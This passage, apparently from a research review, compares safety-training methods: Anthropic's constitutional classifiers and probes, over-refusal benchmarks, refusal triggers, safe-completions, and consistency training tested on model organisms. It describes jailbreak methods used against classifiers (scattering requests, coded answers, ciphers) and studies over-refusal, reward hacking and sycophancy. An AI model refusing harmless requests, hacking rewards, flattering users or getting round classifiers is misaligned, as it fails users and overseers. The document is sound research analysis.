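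The Granite results are evidence against a general link between consistency and calibration, which Pinneri and Louizos describe as deeply connected. *UniGuard* (2026) also casts doubt on this link, although it didn't train for consistency across paraphrases. Its accuracy depended mainly on one part of the training and its calibration on another. Removing the calibration part raised the calibration error by 18.5 to 28.1 percentage points on three tests but affected detection much less. A developer who needs reliable confidence scores should probably train for them directly.

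### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their classifiers have a narrower purpose, which is to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They produced the training data in four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of harmful topics (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and harmless ones (such as school chemistry).
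2. A language model without safety training writes prompts on each topic, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Further processing rewords, translates and disguises these examples, sometimes in several ways at once.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

If the company changes its rules, it can generate new data without asking people to label it. Including harmless topics as well as harmful ones improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, which fits the earlier finding that paraphrase augmentation needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Adding more kinds of rewording generally helped too.

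To check that a reworded request was still the same request, the researchers gave both versions to a model without safeguards and kept the reworded one only if the two answers overlapped enough. When the danger lies in the information, this is a sensible test of whether a change is morally irrelevant. It wouldn't work for a quarrel, where two versions can get the same verdict even though their facts differ.

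The output classifier has to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. By the end of its training, its score at each point is the highest so far, because a system can't resume an answer it has stopped. The classifier could still stop an answer too late, after the dangerous details had appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 attempted jailbreaks and found that in 117 of them (1.17%), the text released before a block contained harmful information.

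They first built a prototype and paid outsiders to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the methods they reported did this, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted one to count. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to attack had little practical value.

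In the most successful reports, attackers replaced the harmful question with a milder one or drew out very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that these methods exploited the grading more than the classifiers, since many of the answers were less useful than their scores implied. A question that leaves out the dangerous substance is also arguably a different question rather than a rewording of the original.

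A later version, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons, was practical enough to use. New kinds of jailbreak succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

People who ask about chemistry get many more false alarms. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the main model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' false-alarm rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on easier exam questions. The input classifier also had instructions to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. This prevents one way of hiding a request, but it also blocks people who invent languages for fun.

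These results are attack success rates and refusal rates, not flip rates, so they don't show whether a harmless chemistry question that the system blocks in one wording would get through in another.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, questioned the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's accounts differ on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, while Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports one in the bug bounty programme. The later count may include the public test that Anthropic held from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

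### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the earlier system. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. An attacker could also have the model answer in metaphors or substitute names that made sense only alongside the prompt. Both kinds of attack usually made the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

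The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. This gives up some of the output classifier's independence from the prompt's wording, but it makes coded answers easier to recognise. Context can also matter for ordinary answers, since "I completely agree with you" is harmless or harmful depending on what the user said.

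Reading everything with a capable classifier is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's activations, scores every exchange at almost no cost. If the score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During training, the researchers average the probe's score over 16 tokens, which reduces the effect of a single alarming word. For example, if one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% probability of harm. When the probe is in use, a running average of recent scores has the same effect.

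A second change deals with harmful answers that have harmless openings. Two answers may begin the same way before one turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each position by exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores then add little to the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score later.

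The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities / attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
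| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly saves compute if the first used about as much as Sharma and colleagues reported, since it adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the main model. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

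In the paper's own comparison, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05%. The fall looks larger in the introduction, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate from 2025, but those two figures come from different classifiers, thresholds and samples of traffic.

The 0.05% figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, and fewer than 1% of those exchanges ended in a refusal. Other companies use similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier first checks whether the topic is biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes withstand requests written in cipher better than separate language models do.

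Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of paid testing. But experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government testers in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

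### Most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests an accurate classifier blocks can still be harmless. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 16% of its 5,945 blocks are correct.

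With h for the harmful share, d for the detection rate and a for the false-alarm rate,

share of blocks that are correct = hd / (hd + (1 − h)a)

The same classifier looks much better on a test set with many harmful prompts:

| Harmful share of requests | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 6.5% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share of blocks that are correct from 16% to 66%. Catching every harmful request would raise it only to 17%. A developer who wants fewer wrongful blocks should therefore reduce false alarms first.

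*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a test on 945 answers, 6.5% of which were harmful. One way of running the test produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss than another, which lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 68.9% to 56.8%.

The calculation also helps in interpreting Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, which means 500 blocks per million requests, including the correct ones. If 1,000 of the million were harmful requests of the kind the system targets, it would miss at least half of them. Such requests are probably much rarer, in which case many of the 500 blocks could still be mistakes.

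False alarms also depend on wording. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. The paper's own model had none. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its classifier. Both results suggest that training can make a separate classifier less likely to flag harmless prompts because of alarming words, as it can for the main model.

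### Moral advice passes through

Classifiers make blocking more stable, but they don't stabilise the moral judgements in a model's advice. When changing the narrator flips the model's verdict on a quarrel, neither answer contains anything dangerous, so an output classifier should let both through. It would also let through both answers in nearly all the flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

Even for refusals, a classifier covers only the topics in its rules. The chemical-weapons classifiers had no training in detecting plans for a bank robbery. With only those classifiers in place, the response to a question about getting into a neighbour's flat would depend on the main model's own training, however the user phrased it.

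A developer could write rules for moral verdicts and train a classifier on them, but the rules would have to specify who was wrong in each kind of quarrel. Pinneri and Louizos's training method would be easier to transfer. Like rate matching, it could move the verdicts on several versions of a quarrel towards a shared target. But their target is skewed towards "unsafe" when the scores are roughly symmetric, because they assume that a wrongful block does less damage than a harmful answer. Neither verdict on a quarrel is the cautious one, since blaming an innocent person is no safer than excusing a guilty one.

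## How much over-refusal and lost ability does the training cause?

Most of the methods above make a model refuse more harmless requests, and some also make it worse at ordinary tasks. The size of both effects depends heavily on how researchers measure them. The studies below measure refusals, answer quality and scores on general tests, but not moral verdicts.

### Prompts written to be refused

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, or ask for a definition or a historical fact. All of them are designed to resemble unsafe prompts, so the refusal rate for ordinary users should be far lower than the rate on XSTest.

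The refusal rate also depends on which types of prompt the collection includes. Röttger and colleagues consider some types contrived, including requests for the private details of fictional characters. When they tested GPT-4 in 2023, it fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for fictional characters' private details. It refused none of the prompts with double meanings or figures of speech, which people use every day.

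*OR-Bench* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite each harmful prompt into five that should be safe but still set off a refusal. The instructions forbid words such as "legal", which would signal innocence, and "illegal", which would signal guilt. The dataset has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, with a smaller set that is still difficult for strong models. Because the instructions ask for prompts close to the line between harmless and harmful, some of the prompts may not be clearly harmless.

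WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts can reveal over-refusal that XSTest misses, as they did for the model trained only on harmful prompts. But few people put an innocent question inside an elaborate role-play, so these prompts aren't typical either.

Refusal rates can be far lower on real traffic than on the test sets. For Anthropic's latest classifiers, the rate on real traffic is 0.05%, including correct refusals. The test sets are more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting how many users it will refuse.

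### What a refusal count leaves out

Röttger and colleagues read every response themselves and sorted it into one of three categories. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest an alternative. Partial refusal mixes the two, such as a warning that killing time is unsafe followed by a list of ways to pass the time at an airport.

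The measured over-refusal rate can change a lot depending on how responses are judged and whether partial refusals count. With its original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 judged the same responses and counted 30.4% as full refusals and 5.6% as partial. A program that looked for stock phrases counted 48.4% as refusals. If partial refusals are included, the over-refusal rate for the same responses could therefore be 60%, 36% or 48%. Phrase matching can also mistake an answer for a refusal, as it did when a response about disposing of a dead hamster began by saying sorry about the hamster.

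*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) keeps partial refusal as a separate category in a newer set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. It also adds multi-turn conversations to test whether a model uses the context it is given.

None of these counts measures how good the answers are. If a model gave someone the wrong instructions for stopping a Python process, XSTest's rule would still record full compliance. Training can therefore make answers worse without changing the refusal rate. General tests detect some of this damage, such as the collapse of gpt-oss-20b after one version of BCT, but they don't show whether a model still gives good answers to harmless questions that look harmful. To find out, researchers would have to grade those answers as well as count the refusals.

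### How harmless words become triggers

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how strengthening a model's refusal of harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. One reason is that an alarming phrase can come to predict a refusal, as the calculation about "break into" showed.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extends this explanation to words that don't sound alarming. Suppose a training prompt asks for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. As the model learns to refuse the prompt, it can also learn to associate refusal with phrases like "can you help me" and "create a video". The paper calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

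To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training prompts but keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about lawfully opening the cabinet and retrieving them. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless prompt at the paper's three levels of distance. Level 1 is a plain paraphrase, Level 2 may drop one detail, and Level 3 may drop so many that the prompt becomes little more than a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

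The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything. The training minimised

α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless prompts)

The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Prompt | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
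| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is weak evidence for triggers, because with α = 1 the model trained only on refusals and learned to refuse almost everything. The α = 0.2 results are more informative, and they show that refusals became less common as prompts moved away from the training prompts, but the model still refused nearly half of the Level 3 prompts. A plain paraphrase made almost no difference, so rewording the request would rarely have helped an honest user.

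Kim and Kim tested the role of particular words more directly. They took 256 harmful training prompts whose answers explained the danger but contained no stock refusal. They added one only to the answers for prompts containing a chosen word, such as "steal", which changed about 51 answers. They did this separately for five words and tested each resulting model on 50 harmless prompts per word.

| Word in the harmless prompt | Answered, no stock refusals | Answered, stock refusals tied to this word | Answered, stock refusals tied to another word (average) |
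|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

On average, Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.6 percentage points fewer prompts when the stock refusals were tied to the word in the prompt, and 2.5 points fewer when they were tied to another word. Since the training prompts were the same throughout, this is good evidence that the model learned to associate refusals with particular words. For "money", however, most of the drop occurred whichever word the refusals were tied to. The "kill" result is also weak, because six points is only three prompts.

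Shared words don't explain every case of over-refusal. In another experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a model trained on harmful prompts and general instructions refused 96% of grade-school arithmetic problems but only 57% of ordinary chatbot requests. Arithmetic problems have little in common with harmful requests. The balance of the training may have made refusal the model's default response to anything unfamiliar.

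Over-refusal can also arise without training. Röttger and colleagues added a standing safety instruction to Mistral-7B's prompt. Full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe ones.

### Adding harmless lookalikes

If harmless parts of harmful prompts trigger refusals, a developer can train the model to answer harmless prompts that contain those parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does this with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training set, and compares them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set.

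| Llama 3 8B, uncensored version | Before training | General instructions | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Arithmetic problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Attack success on SORRY-Bench, another such set | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

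The lookalikes were far more effective than the general instructions, with about a ninetieth as many examples. Refusals still rose on every harmless test in these results, although the paper claims that the lookalikes bring refusals below the level before training. The researchers measured refusals and successful attacks by searching for stock phrases, so the figures contain the kind of error that Röttger and colleagues found.

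To limit over-refusal, the harmless prompts have to be close to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with Level 2 rewrites, refusals of ordinary chatbot requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With Level 3 rewrites, they rose to 60.3%. SORRY-Bench attacks also succeeded less often, at 3.5% with Level 2 and 4.2% with Level 3.

Other experiments with lookalikes had better results. Adding WildJailbreak's harmless parts, or the harmless prompts from López-Ávila and colleagues' political pairs, brought refusals of similar harmless prompts below 5%. The two prompts in a political pair can be about the same event or institution and differ only in the request, with one asking the model to explain it and the other to campaign about it, so the topic alone doesn't reveal the right response. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement.

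A developer still needs to find what triggers the refusals. To cover more triggers, López-Ávila and colleagues also generated harmless prompts from a grid that pairs alarming words with innocent settings, such as morphine in a chemistry course or liquidating assets in venture capital. A grid like this covers only the words and settings that someone thought to include.

### Explaining the danger without a stock refusal

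Kim and Kim's remedy changes the training answers instead of the prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions and on harmful requests paired with a bare refusal, a reason, or both. The gap between training on reasons and training on bare refusals widened as they added more safety examples.

| Safety examples | Safe XSTest prompts answered: bare refusals | Both | Reasons only | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered: bare refusals | Reasons only |
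|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% | 3% | 2% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% | 0% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% | 1% | 3% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% | 1% | 2% |

With 1,024 examples, the model trained on reasons answered 71% of the safe prompts, compared with 24% after training on bare refusals. It also answered 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, up from 1% with bare refusals. The increase was larger on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, where compliance rose from 0% to 8% for Mistral-7B and from 1% to 7% for Gemma-2-9B.

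With 256 safety examples in each case, moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance with safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised it to 55%. A friendly fixed opening that thanked the user for asking, followed by the reason, gave only 44%. So repeating the same opening lowers compliance with safe prompts even when the opening contains no refusal.

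A fixed opening probably makes it easy for the model to decide from a few surface cues. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the model's first token, which is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token. On harmful prompts, the entropy was 0.04 nats after training with stock refusals and 1.11 nats after training on reasons alone. On safe XSTest prompts, it was 0.25 and 0.84 nats, respectively.

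The reason also needs to name the requested act. Compliance on the safe prompts was 80% when the reasons did this and 66% when they referred vaguely to "this kind of behaviour". Length made little difference. Compliance was 74% with a single sentence of explanation, about as long as a bare refusal. The researchers found the same pattern without training when they put a few worked examples in the prompt. Compliance was 81% when the examples gave only reasons and 52% when they also contained stock refusals.

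The size of the measured improvement depends on the judge. Kim and Kim's judge for harmless prompts counts any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the requested information follows. Training on stock refusals encourages the model to open with such disclaimers, so some of the difference may come from unnecessary apologies rather than withheld answers. For the model trained on 256 reasons, compliance on XSTest was 71% under this strict judge, 74% according to human raters, and 81% under a more lenient judge.

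The recipe is also not clearly better than what companies already use. Under the same strict judge, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the safe prompts and 7% of AdvBench's harmful ones.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.9% on arithmetic problems after training on bare refusals and 69.2% after training on reasons, while Gemma-2-9B scored 58.2% and 65.0%. Kim and Kim describe the effect on general ability as negligible, but these differences are larger than that suggests. Since they have no consistent direction, they may come from the instability of training on so few examples. The comparison has no scores from before the training, so it can't show how much ability the models lost overall from the safety training.

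### Rewarding safe and useful answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 using an approach that doesn't limit the model to either full compliance or refusal. The paper begins with an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. o3 answered the request worded like an engineering specification but refused the one that openly asked how to do it.

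Their method starts with supervised fine-tuning that teaches three types of response. The model answers harmless questions in full, gives only general information when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative.

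In an invented example, a question has both honest and dangerous uses. A full answer with helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0.1 scores 0.1, and a bare refusal with h = 0.05 and s = 1 scores 0.05. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, scores 0.6, so training favours it. In a second example, the question is harmless, and a full answer scores 1, above a polite redirection with h = 0.5. But if the safety grader reacts to an alarming word and gives the full answer s = 0.3, the redirection scores higher. The method can therefore reproduce over-refusal as polite redirection if the grader has the same fault as the models in XSTest.

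Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same design and the same amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which are more realistic than XSTest's. Another model rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. The safe-completions model scored slightly but significantly higher on harmless and ambiguous prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious ones. It was also safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe overall on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

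Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 also did better than o3. Reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and judged it more helpful by 56% to 32%. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

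These helpfulness scores don't measure how often a model refuses. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2, and a concrete alternative 3, so a model could raise its average by redirecting people more politely, without answering any more of their questions. XSTest counts a response that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, so such a response could raise the helpfulness score without lowering the XSTest refusal rate. The large gain on malicious prompts probably comes mostly from better refusals, which are useful but don't reduce over-refusal.

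*ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing its decision to refuse. An honest user whose question is wrongly refused would get a better explanation but would still not get an answer.

Judging the answer instead of the apparent intention should also make verdicts more stable across rewordings, for the same reason that an output classifier can. Yuan and colleagues' example supports this, since GPT-5 withheld the details that o3 had given in response to the specification, but one example isn't enough to estimate a flip rate. Intention still matters under OpenAI's policy, which tells the model to refuse even general information to someone who says they plan to cause harm.

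### The methods side by side

The table gives one gain and one drawback for each method. Most rows compare a model before and after training, but the rows for matched pairs, reasons and safe-completions compare two ways of training a model.

| Method | Study | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts and rewordings | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Llama 2 7B | WildJailbreak attack success: 71.0% to 0.2% | Disguised harmless prompts refused: 0.8% to 54.4% |
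| The same with harmless lookalikes | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Llama 2 7B | WildJailbreak attack success: 71.0% to 1.7% | Disguised harmless prompts refused: 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Matched political pairs | López-Ávila and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts in held-out pairs refused: 32.9% to 4.2% | Harmful prompts in those pairs refused: 91.9% to 87.7% |
| Lookalikes made from triggers | *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | HEx-PHI attack success: 84.6% to 2.1% | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused: 16.8% to 59.2% |
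| BCT | Irpan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attack success: 67.8% to 2.9% | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered: 98.1% to 73.1% |
| ACT | Irpan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attack success: 67.8% to 52.2% | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered: 98.1% to 95.2% |
| Attention matching | Gautam and colleagues | Five open models; Qwen3-4B for the cost | Average ClearHarm attack success: 35% to 27% | ClearHarm attack success on Qwen3-4B: 6% to 27% |
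| OPCT | Han and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Adaptive attack success on HarmBench requests: 100% to 1% | GPQA-Diamond science score: 57% to 38% |
| RMCT | Gupta and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Best of four methods on five untrained kinds of cue | Chose answer D on 54% of multiple-choice questions without a cue |
| Searched rewordings and embedding changes | Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests on which any of five attacks worked: 100% to 36% | Safe XSTest prompts answered: 66% to 46% |
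| Varied latent changes | Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness score on code-style requests: 23.3 to 6.3 | OR-Bench prompts refused: 5.6% to 12.5% |
| Adaptive rewriter | Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak attack success: 58.6% to 6.4% | Disguised harmless prompts answered: 98.8% to 69.9% |
| Consistency training of a guard model | Pinneri and Louizos | Llama Guard 3 1B | ToxiGen answers rated unsafe that flipped: 79.5% to 36.8% | ToxiGen answers rated safe that flipped: 1.3% to 2.9% |
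| Input and output classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success of new jailbreaks: 86% to under 5% | Refusals on real traffic: up 0.38 points |
| Reasons instead of bare refusals | Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe XSTest prompts answered: 24% to 71% | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered: 1% to 3% |
| Safe-completions instead of refusal training | Yuan and colleagues | A model similar to o4-mini | More helpful in 53% of human comparisons, less helpful in 30% | Slightly less safe on malicious ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity |

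The rows can't be ranked directly because the models had different starting points, the judges and training settings differed, and the attacks ranged from fixed prompts to an attacker trained against each model. The harmless prompts differ as much, since a model can pass XSTest and still refuse a third of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts. Two teams even got very different results for BCT on Gemma 3 27B with the same test set.

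A fair comparison would train the same model with each method, adjust the settings until attacks succeeded equally often, and then compare refusals and answer quality on the same harmless prompts. If attack success still differed, someone would have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that over-refusal doesn't obviously cause harm, so some of it is acceptable if the model becomes much safer. That seems right when the model refuses a question about James Bond, but less so when it refuses a parent who needs to know whether a child has swallowed something poisonous.

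## Can a model become more consistent without judging better?

A model is invariant when its verdicts agree across wordings, so it can become more invariant without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model judges ten quarrels, each in many wordings. On six of them it gives the right verdict in 80% of the wordings, and on the other four in 30%, so its average accuracy is 60%. A developer then trains it to always give its most common verdict on each quarrel. The model is now always right about six quarrels and always wrong about the other four, so its flip rate falls to zero while its accuracy stays at 60%.

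The training leaves users with one of those four quarrels worse off. Before it, a user who tried three wordings had about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³, if the wordings are independent) of getting the right verdict at least once. If the answers conflicted, the user could also tell that the case was doubtful. After the training, all three wordings get the same wrong verdict.

Only one of the experiments below trains a model on moral questions and tests its moral verdicts. The others concern sycophancy about arithmetic, cheating on tasks, handwritten digits and the logical relation between two sentences.

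### Making a fault permanent

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model is already bad. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion weights to create 108 "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault. There were four kinds of fault:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is marked instead of doing the task
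- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects
- spurious correlation, in which a model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating
- sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem

They then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the faulty model produces its own new training answers. One method has the model write three answers and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Another has it produce three answers in different ways, and a separate model picks the best. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with one given in another format, a fourth has the model revise a draft, and a fifth attaches the model's own score to its answer. The remaining two methods, BCT and ACT, use clean and wrapped prompts.

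The table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training, the share of runs in which the rate fell, and the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five self-labelling methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
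| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani think the effect depends on how stable each fault is. The sycophantic models nearly always praised and confirmed the user's answer, so consistency training reinforced the sycophancy. The reward hackers used many different tricks, so it reduced the reward hacking. As evidence, they compared the training answers of a small and a large model, which diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But two models can differ even if each is stable under rewording, so the comparison supports the explanation only indirectly.

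The large effects of ACT and BCT could partly reflect damage to the models' general ability. In the paper's appendix, models trained with these methods scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while models trained with the other five scored about 52%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The appendix tables don't fully agree with one another, but on these figures the damage was severe. A damaged model may be unable to carry out a clever trick, which would reduce reward hacking, or to correct a user's arithmetic, which would increase sycophancy.

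The results also varied with model size. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the five self-labelling methods increased reward hacking, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment. Each combination of model and method had only one run, so these reversals are preliminary.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are never less likely to show the fault, the chosen answer is at least as likely to show it as a single random answer, and generating more candidates can't reduce that probability. If higher-scoring answers are never more likely to show the fault, the chosen answer is at most as likely to show it as a random one, and generating more candidates can't increase that probability.

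For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and 20% of those are faulty, while the other half get a high score and 40% of those are faulty. A random answer is faulty 30% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty with probability ⅛ × 20% + ⅞ × 40% = 37.5%. If the two fault rates were swapped, it would be faulty only 22.5% of the time. If they were equal, choosing by score would not change the fault rate.

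In most of the experiments, η varied by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. The proposition therefore implies that selection should matter little, and the results of a further test on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with this. With the method that keeps the most probable answer, the reported reduction was 17.1% when the model wrote a single answer, 19.5% when it chose from four, and 9.8% when it chose from sixteen.

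Since selection couldn't explain the changes, Africa and Mani attribute them mainly to distribution shift, a difference between the training answers as a whole and what the model would normally write. In a control experiment that partly supports this explanation, they trained faulty models on each model's own most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods.

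But the paper's measure of distribution shift doesn't explain these results well. It is the KL divergence between the training answers and the model's ordinary answers to the same prompts. When the model writes one answer and trains on it, the two distributions are almost the same, apart from somewhat less randomness in the sampling, so the measure should be small. Yet the behaviour changed a lot. The choice of prompts may matter more, since fine-tuning on any new prompts can change what a model does elsewhere.

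Sycophancy is a partial exception. It hardly changed on average in the control experiment (−0.7 points), but four of the five self-labelling methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to sycophancy. But the two largest increases, 7.8 and 6.0 points, came from revising a draft and from attaching a score to an answer. As the paper describes them, neither method chooses among several answers, so the proposition doesn't cover them.

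### Would good training answers prevent it?

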